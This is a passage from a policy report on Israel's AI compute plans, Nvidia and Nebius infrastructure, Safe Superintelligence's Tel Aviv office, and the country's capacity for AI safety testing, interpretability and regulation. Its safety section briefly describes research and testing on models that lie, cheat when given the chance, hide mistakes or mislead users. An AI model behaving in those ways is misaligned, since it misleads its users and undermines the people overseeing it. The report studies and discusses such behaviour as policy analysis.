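Nvidia also plans a 64-megawatt data centre at Mevo Carmel, beside one of its existing sites, at a cost of about $1.5 billion. All Israel News describes it as a future laboratory for the company. If each processor takes two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site could run about 30,000 of them. This is a problem for Sobelman and Genkin's proposal to count every processor on Israeli soil, because the laboratory could account for almost a third of the government's target of 100,000 even if nobody outside Nvidia could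 use it.

### The national supercomputer

The Israel Innovation Authority opened a tender for a shared machine in December 2024. The terms, set out in the Authority's *Large Models' Training Lab to Accelerate AI Research* (2024), required the operator to provide at least 1,000 GPUs in Israel, charge eligible users less than the market price, and offer expert help with preparing data and planning training. In return, the operator would receive 55% or 66% of an approved budget, up to NIS 160 million.

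Nebius beat three other proposals. It promised 16,000 petaflops, four times the minimum, in a project worth more than NIS 500 million, according to JNS's *Nebius to build Jewish state’s National AI Supercomputer*. (One petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) Nebius's founder, Arkady Volozh, who used to run the Russian internet company Yandex, is an Israeli citizen, and the company has a large research centre in Tel Aviv.

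If Nebius receives the full NIS 160 million, the grant rates imply an approved budget of about NIS 240 million to NIS 290 million, or roughly half the project. Nebius is presumably funding the rest as a commercial investment, which would explain why only 1,000 of the system's roughly 4,000 B200 processors are for subsidised use.

Applications opened on 18 January 2026. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026), 70% of the subsidised computing goes to companies that are training models and 30% to university groups doing basic research. Companies must ask for at least 16 processors and universities for at least eight, for between one and six months. If demand exceeds supply, the Authority chooses by criteria such as innovation and business potential. With all 1,000 processors available at once, the supercomputer could serve at most 43 companies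 and 37 research groups at a time. Nagel's committee had wanted room for 100 companies and 50 groups, so the shortage of places is smaller than the gap between 1,000 and 60,000 processors suggests, but each user gets much less computing power.

The Authority did not name any recipients when it opened applications, nor did Globes in August, when it called the machine inadequate for industry and universities. Without a list of users and projects, it is hard to judge that assessment or to know whether anyone is training an Israeli language model on the machine.

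The Authority promised computing "without reliance on foreign infrastructure". The machine is in Israel, but the state leases it from Nebius, a Dutch-based company. If Nebius withdrew, the processors already installed would keep working for some time, and its Tel Aviv staff are the kind of local technicians Sobelman and Genkin would count on to run them. The state would also need a legal right to take over the site, and none appears in the Authority's summary of the tender.

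### What 1,000 processors can train

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the model.

Shmidman and colleagues ran about 130 billion tokens through their 24-billion-parameter model in the main phase of its Hebrew training. The rule gives 6 × 24 billion × 130 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²² operations.

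Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.25 petaflops for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training. (Nebius's figure works out to 4 petaflops per processor, probably for less precise arithmetic.) Processors spend much of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes they achieve 40% of the rated speed. At that rate, a thousand B200s would perform 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

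Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. The California law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about five times that many. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger.

| Training run | Operations | On 16 B200s | On 1,000 | On 4,000 |
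|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dicta's 24-billion-parameter model, main phase | 1.9 × 10²² | 15 days | 6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 220 years | 3.5 years | 11 months |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 years | 18 years | 4.4 years |

The smallest grant a company can request is sixteen processors for one month, which would be enough to repeat the main phase of Dicta's training. A real project would need several times more for trial runs, failures and the later stages that teach a model to answer questions. That would still be a small part of the subsidised capacity, so lack of computing is no longer a good reason not to adapt a foreign model to Hebrew.

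No applicant could train a frontier model on this machine. An applicant that received all 1,000 subsidised processors for the maximum six months would have about a seventh of the computing needed to reach California's threshold for a frontier model.

### The price of 100,000

The government's target of 100,000 processors is big enough for a frontier training run. Even at B200 speeds, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine weeks. But Globes put the price of a Vera Rubin processor at $135,000, so 100,000 would cost $13.5 billion. At 3.0 to 3.7 shekels to the dollar, that is 13 to 17 years of the Directorate's NIS 3 billion annual budget. If the purchases were spread over that period, the earliest processors would be obsolete long before the order was complete.

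The Directorate had expected NIS 2.5 billion for processors, enough to buy about 5,000 or 6,000. The Finance Ministry then said the Directorate's budget would grow by only NIS 1 billion. Officials now seem ready to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 processors, and hope that private companies such as Mega Or and Shonfeld Data Services will buy tens of thousands more, perhaps as many as 60,000. Local owners would be harder for a foreign government to pressure than Nebius, but they would still depend on Nvidia for replacement processors.

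Those companies also need electricity. In the summer of 2026 the Public Utilities Authority stopped approving grid connections for data centres for four months while it reconsidered its policy. The decision froze dozens of planned sites. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, dropped its plan to enter Israel, and Mega Or's shares fell 22% in a month.

The Directorate says Israel can supply two gigawatts, which would cover most of the demand. If a Vera Rubin processor takes about three kilowatts with cooling, 100,000 would need about 300 megawatts, well within that total. Getting connections approved in time is harder. The Directorate is working on new criteria that could favour developers with proof of financing and good relations with Nvidia. Such criteria would make sense if the aim is to avoid reserving power for empty buildings, but they would also give a foreign supplier some influence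 over who gets Israeli electricity.

In August the government was planning to avoid the delays by building the state's own supercomputer in another country, which supporters say would be much faster. Officials in the Prime Minister's Office were still arguing about the plan. Speed may be a good reason to train a model abroad, since Israel could bring the finished parameters home. But a foreign site is a poor place to run the systems that Askal worries about. If a hospital or power station depended on a computer abroad, the host government could cut it off, as could anyone who damaged the connection.

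### Safe Superintelligence in Tel Aviv

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has said very little in public. It says it aims to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that is more capable than people and does them no harm. On 27 July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia. According to their joint statement (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia made a "substantial investment" in SSI, and access to Vera Rubin systems will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The companies didn't mention Tel Aviv or say where the new computers would be.

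Most other details come from the press. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia invested $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion and its valuation at $32 billion, and notes that the company had released no notable models or research papers.

SSI has an office in Tel Aviv, where it has advertised for staff. Globes' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence leases Tel Aviv offices* reported in February 2025 that the company had rented at most half a floor, about 830 square metres, in the Midtown tower. SSI declined to comment.

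A month later, Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* named four employees. Yair Carmon, who studies how to make machine learning more stable and reliable, had taken unpaid leave from Tel Aviv University. Yaron Brodsky had worked on image editing at Google. Shahar Papini came from the blockchain company StarkWare, and Nitzan Tor, a prize-winning mathematician, came from an algorithmic trading company. An industry executive told the newspaper that SSI had no team leaders and no real division of work between Tel Aviv and Palo Alto, its California base.

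Reports of the office's size are hard to reconcile. In March 2025 Globes believed that SSI had suspended hiring, but in April its article *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* (2025) reported that the company was recruiting "many dozens" in Tel Aviv. By August 2026 the newspaper counted just over 50 employees across both offices. Either the recruitment fell well short or Tel Aviv now has most of the staff, and no published figure shows which.

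Co-founder Daniel Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta on 29 June 2025. Sutskever took over, with the third founder, Daniel Levy, as president, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. The company has since raised money from Nvidia, so it evidently didn't depend on Gross.

The latest report of a product, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), reported in late August that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected the company's first language model within days. Unnamed experts speculated that the model could update its parameters as it read, whereas existing models' parameters stay fixed after training. Sutskever had confirmed none of this. One expert warned that constant learning might change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so even if the rumour is right, it is little evidence of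 how safe the model would be.

SSI has no visible tie to the Innovation Authority. The investors named by the company and the press are all private, including the Israeli funds OurCrowd and VentureIsrael, and a company with $7 billion has little need for the Authority's grants. If SSI left, Israel would keep the researchers who chose to stay but would have no claim on their unpublished work.

### Competition for researchers

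Supporters of foreign laboratories argue that the laboratories train people on equipment few local companies could afford, and that some of those people later start companies. Nvidia's networking teams are good evidence of the training, but the evidence on new companies is more mixed. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz founded doubleAI after years at Mobileye under Intel's ownership, but Shashua had built Mobileye long before Intel bought it. Nvidia has promised laboratories at Kiryat Tivon where its staff can work with startups, though these are at least five years away.

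The same laboratories also compete with Israeli employers for a small group of people. Globes estimated that the Israelis SSI might want to hire number in the hundreds. Most are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and Microsoft and Nvidia want to hire them too. Industry sources told the newspaper that leading AI experts start at NIS 50,000 to 60,000 a month and that senior ones earn about NIS 100,000. Universities can hardly match these salaries, and while Carmon is on leave, Tel Aviv University has one fewer person to train the next researchers. Nvidia wants about 5,000 more employees, though many of them will be chip and software engineers, while the Directorate is trying to bring home only 100 scientists.

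Foreign owners can also change their plans. Intel halted construction of a multi-billion-dollar chip factory in Israel in 2024. A research laboratory is easier to close than a half-built factory because it has less equipment to abandon, but its staff can take their skills to another employer. Whether they stay in Israel depends on who is hiring. When AI21 laid off most of its staff, Nebius, another foreign owner, reportedly hired AI21's engineers in Tel Aviv.

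## What Israel can do about AI safety

Different kinds of AI safety work have different requirements. Researchers need a model's parameters to study how it works inside. Testers need access to the model and knowledge of the relevant danger to check whether it would help with a cyberattack or mislead its users. Protecting a model from thieves and attackers requires security engineers, and making a developer disclose risks requires a law or a contract. Israel has university groups that study models' inner workings and at least one company that tests models for foreign developers. None of the state's published plans sets up a body to test frontier models, and the state has few ways to make a developer disclose anything.

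### Looking inside models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its answers. It matters for safety because a model's internal state may contain information that its answers leave out. Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Haifa and Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University lead two of the main Israeli groups.

Amos Azaria of Ariel University and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University published an early result in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They gave language models true and false statements and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then trained a small classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones using only those numbers. The classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

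Zorik Gekhman, Eyal Ben David, Hadas Orgad and colleagues, from the Technion and Google, took this further in *Inside-Out* (2025). They measured how often a model ranked right answers to factual questions above wrong ones, once using outward signs, such as the probability the model gave each answer, and once using a classifier that read the model's activations. The classifier scored 40% higher on average, so if outward signs gave a score of 50%, the classifier would typically score about 70%. In some cases a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although the classifier ranked that answer above all the wrong ones.

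A tester who only reads a model's answers could therefore underestimate its knowledge. The experiment was about facts, though, and a model's intentions would be harder to study because researchers have no answer key for training the classifier. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Gekhman and colleagues used open-weight models from Meta, Google and Mistral, so they did not need an Israeli one. This work does not need a huge computer either. The smallest university grant on the national supercomputer is eight B200 processors with a total of about 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than three times what Jamba Large's parameters take up.

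Public money for such research is harder to find. In the April 2025 National AI Program, the Israel Innovation Authority and its partners in TELEM promised to support joint work by universities and companies on trustworthy AI, specifically in Hebrew and Arabic, but did not say how much they would spend. The clearest example of the Authority's own support is Azaria's grant for detecting made-up answers from Hebrew models, one of 17 small language grants the Authority made in 2023.

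The Authority has done more on privacy. It plans to develop tools for removing personal details from data, and in *AI model training, and privacy-enhancing technologies RFI* (2025) it asked companies what they needed. These tools would protect the patients whose records go into a hospital's model, but they wouldn't show whether the model gives safe advice.

TELEM's planned research institute would have been a good place for interpretability research, because it was to focus on unclassified work and mainly produce academic papers. But the government would have provided only 10% to 20% of the budget, with donors paying the rest. The Directorate's new institute is not a substitute, because it puts existing AI to use.

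### Testing frontier models

Testers typically check a model for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks in an isolated environment, such as finding weaknesses in a practice network, and counting how often it succeeds. They can also check whether it follows instructions when it has a chance to cheat. They need the developer's permission to test a closed model, preferably before release, while the developer can still fix any problems they find.

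The government's plans do not provide for model testing. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) lists eight provisions of the June resolution, none of which mentions it. The closest is a national effort on cyber AI, physical AI and deepfakes. The Israeli army may test models in secret, since the 2025 program leaves defence to other bodies, but secret tests would be of little help to a hospital choosing a system.

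In the 2025 program, the Israel Innovation Authority describes Israel as an active and influential participant in "the AI Safety Institutes", the OECD and other forums, but it names no Israeli institute and describes no tests. Israel was not one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. Israelis may have attended meetings or commented on documents, which is useful but doesn't require the ability to test a model.

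Ziv Katzir, then director of the National AI Program, represented Israel on the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report reviewed existing research and panel members commented on it, so the seat gave Israel input on the science but no capacity to test AI models.

The Directorate has shown more interest in safety than the June resolution suggests. Askal presented his strategy at the Israeli embassy in Washington that month. FDD's *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026) reports that he divided the mission into "security for AI" (making sure models are safe to use) and "AI for cyber" (using AI to defend networks). He also said that Israel intends to invest in AI ethics.

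FDD, a Washington research institute that wants closer cooperation with Israel, argues that Israelis could help with the American government's new review of AI models. The review is voluntary and gives officials 30 days to assess a model before its release. FDD suggests that Israelis could study how attackers manipulate models, poison their training data or turn them against the networks they protect.

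That would be valuable, but the Directorate has yet to show that it can do it. It has about 20 staff, and Globes reported that the new employees came from the Defence Ministry, the Prime Minister's Office and the Finance Ministry's accounting division. The work FDD describes also mostly concerns outside attackers. Testers need different experiments to find a model that misleads its users without any attacker's help.

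The state's other plans concern products rather than general models. In its April 2026 draft, the Israel Innovation Authority proposed certifying the safety of autonomous systems and making Israel a "global validation hub" for AI applications. A news aggregator has also reported a proposal for an "Israeli Safety Card" for autonomous systems, but the June resolution's announced provisions don't include one. Such a card would be most useful if independent testers had to approve it, rather than manufacturers filling it in themselves.

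The validation plan includes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under temporarily relaxed rules while the regulator watches. The 2025 program describes experiments that last about two years and get harder in stages. The regulator compares the harms it expected with the ones that occur. Israel wants to start during early development, whereas the EU's sandboxes are for nearly finished products. This could work well for a driverless bus, which has a defined job and a transport regulator. It may suit a frontier model less well, because the model has thousands of uses and its developer would probably replace it several times in two years.

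Much of Israel's visible skill in testing AI models is at Irregular, a private company that the Israelis Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Irregular runs models in simulated networks to measure how well the models can attack or defend those networks. OpenAI and Anthropic cited its work in the safety documentation for their 2025 models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respectively. In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding, led by the American investors Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

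Irregular is good evidence that Israelis can test frontier models without building one. But its customers include the developers whose models it tests, and Israeli ministries have no right to the results just because the founders are Israeli. A ministry could hire Irregular, but the ministry would then depend on testers who also need the developers' business. Independent testers also don't fit well into either group that can get subsidised time on the national supercomputer, because they don't train models or do basic university research.

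### Protecting models from theft and attack

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Lahav worked on this problem before Irregular took its present name. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, Sella Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways attackers might steal a model. They proposed five levels of security, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable states.

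This kind of theft hardly matters for AI21 and Dicta, since anyone can download Jamba2 or Dicta-LM. It matters more for companies such as Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose models are private, and for hospitals, whose models may reveal patients' records. Open-weight models still need protection from tampering, because a hospital that downloads one has to know that nobody has altered its copy.

Israel's large cybersecurity industry should be an advantage here. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Directorate sees the combination of cybersecurity and AI as one of the country's two greatest strengths in the field, the other being practical solutions for places such as battlefields, emergency rooms and classrooms. The newspaper also considers it an advantage that Askal and Yossi Karadi, who heads the National Cyber Directorate, have known each other since their years in intelligence. Their relationship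 may speed up work between their offices, but that benefit could disappear when either official is replaced. Neither office has published a security standard for model developers comparable to RAND's five levels.

### Rules and disclosure

Israel's first policy on AI regulation and ethics was *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wrote with the Justice Ministry's economic lawyers. It covers bias, privacy, lack of human oversight, vulnerability to attack, safety, accountability and intellectual property.

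Its main recommendation was to avoid a general AI law for the time being. Each regulator would decide whether its field needs rules, keep any rules proportionate to the risk, and match them where possible to those of leading countries. The ministries worried that heavy regulation would deprive Israel of some of the technology's benefits. The government has kept to this approach. i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026) describes Israel as betting on "light regulation and heavy investment".

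Regulating by sector makes sense because a health regulator knows more about wrong diagnoses than a general AI office would, and a small startup has to deal with only one authority. The weakness is that nobody is responsible for the underlying model. Suppose a hospital and a bank both build services on the same foreign model, and the developer's own tests showed that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. The health and banking regulators could question the hospital and the bank, but under the 2023 policy neither regulator would have a clear duty to ask the developer what its tests found.

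The 2025 program assigns the tasks under "safe and trustworthy AI" to the Innovation and Justice ministries, not to the Innovation Authority. The ministries are to run a knowledge centre for AI regulation, convene regulators and outside experts, and map how each sector uses AI. The centre advises regulators, coordinates their work and represents Israel abroad. Its listed duties do not include testing models or compelling developers to hand over information.

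Even this advisory centre has had an uncertain start. The Israel Innovation Authority wrote in the program that the Innovation Ministry had founded the centre in early 2024 and that the centre needed more expert staff. But CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI* called it a "planned" centre when reporting a proposal to move it to the Prime Minister's Office, so it may have existed mainly on paper at that point. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ministry also invited experts to join a national forum on the safe use of AI. The program's target for its expert group was four meetings a year, which is enough to comment on a policy but too few to keep up with new models.

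An international treaty and an EU law could add some pressure. Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024 but had not ratified it when the program appeared, so it was not yet binding there. The treaty requires governments to assess and manage AI risks, though it exempts national security. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that serve the European market, including Israeli ones. It places special duties on developers of advanced models, and breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Israelis can read whatever those developers publish as a result, but the developers would have to submit their private reports to European officials.

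The Israeli state has more influence as a customer. In its first call for public-sector AI projects, it chose nine of 33 proposals. It judges applicants partly on how they will manage risks to safety, privacy and human control. It has also planned a guide to buying AI. If that guide required suppliers to hand over their safety test results, ministries could get some disclosure without a new law. A large American developer might refuse because Israel is a small market, but smaller suppliers would find it harder to refuse.

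### What the developers publish

Without such a requirement, Israeli developers decide for themselves what to disclose. In its 2024 paper on Jamba 1.5, AI21 reported results on two public tests, one for abusive language and one for common falsehoods. These are reasonable checks for a business chatbot, but they don't measure whether a model could help an attacker or would break rules to finish a task.

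Dicta's comparison of its largest model with foreign ones tests how well the models work in Hebrew, but not how safely they behave. This omission is understandable, because Dicta's models are small by current standards and probably learned little that is dangerous from Hebrew text. But whether they refuse harmful requests depends heavily on Dicta's own conversation training, and a public set of Hebrew safety tests would show how well that training worked. The tests would cost little and would also help ministries compare foreign models.

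Yoav Shoham of AI21 is more worried about unreliable AI than about catastrophe. He told Calcalist that utopian and apocalyptic forecasts both ignore the technology's limitations. He also complains about systems that are right only 95% of the time, a problem that grows with the length of the task. If a system has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. That failure rate would be a safety problem in a water system.

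His argument is a weaker reason to dismiss larger dangers, because it rests on current limitations that developers are working hard to remove. As systems make fewer mistakes, people will also give them more control, so a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal could do more damage than one that often fails.

SSI's founders take the opposite view of what is at stake. In their June 2024 founding statement, they said they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but not how they would measure whether safety was ahead. Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he favoured building an AI that cares about sentient life, and that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. SSI has published no tests or methods that would let outsiders judge its progress towards these aims. Its Tel Aviv office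 may do excellent safety research, but so far other Israeli researchers can't learn from it.

### Whether oversight needs an Israeli model

One argument for a national model is that people learn how models fail by training them. Some experiments also require control of the training. For instance, researchers might test whether certain data makes a model deceptive by training one copy with the data and one without, then comparing them. They cannot do this with a model that has already been trained abroad.

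But these experiments don't need a frontier model, and many useful ones take less computing than Dicta's Hebrew training did. This argument supports keeping a group of people in Israel who know how to train models, which AI21's layoffs have made harder, but it doesn't support spending billions of shekels on one large model.

An Israeli model would also reveal little about the foreign systems that most Israelis use. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American companies' models before release, although the British government has never trained a frontier model. The institute relies on skilled staff and agreements with the developers. Israel has some people with the necessary skills but no comparable institute to sign such agreements.

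This approach depends on access that developers or their governments could withdraw, as Askal fears. Israeli hospitals would no longer need anyone to check a model they had lost, but Israel's enemies might still be using it. Israeli testers would then have to work from open-weight models and what they had learned before the cut-off. A national model would keep services running, but testers couldn't use it to find out what the foreign model could do.

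The Directorate is still deciding whether to build one. Officials shelved a Hebrew model recommended by Orna Berry's committee after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when millions of shekels had already been spent on it. Globes describes the Directorate's latest step as a call for proposals, but The Quantum Insider's *Israel Launches National Quantum Computer Tender* reports that the government is requesting information on what Israeli companies can do and which approach would suit the country.

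American legislation could make access more secure. In June, FDD reported that Congress was considering two amendments to the annual defence bill, one for joint military research on AI and quantum technology and the other for a US-Israel AI centre. The centre would be in the United States, so Washington would still control access. FDD also wants more money for BIRD, a binational fund that has supported about 1,200 joint projects since 1977. BIRD gets its money back when a product reaches the market, so it is a poor fit for safety tests, which usually produce nothing to sell.

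A testing team would cost little compared with the computers under discussion. Thirty specialists at NIS 60,000 a month, the top of the range Globes gave for leading AI experts' starting pay, would cost about NIS 22 million a year before overheads. That is less than 1% of the Directorate's 2026 budget, or roughly the price of 50 Vera Rubin processors. Hiring them would be difficult because Nvidia, SSI and Irregular want many of the same people and civil service pay is lower. The team would also need legal independence from the Directorate, whose main task is to get more Israelis using AI.
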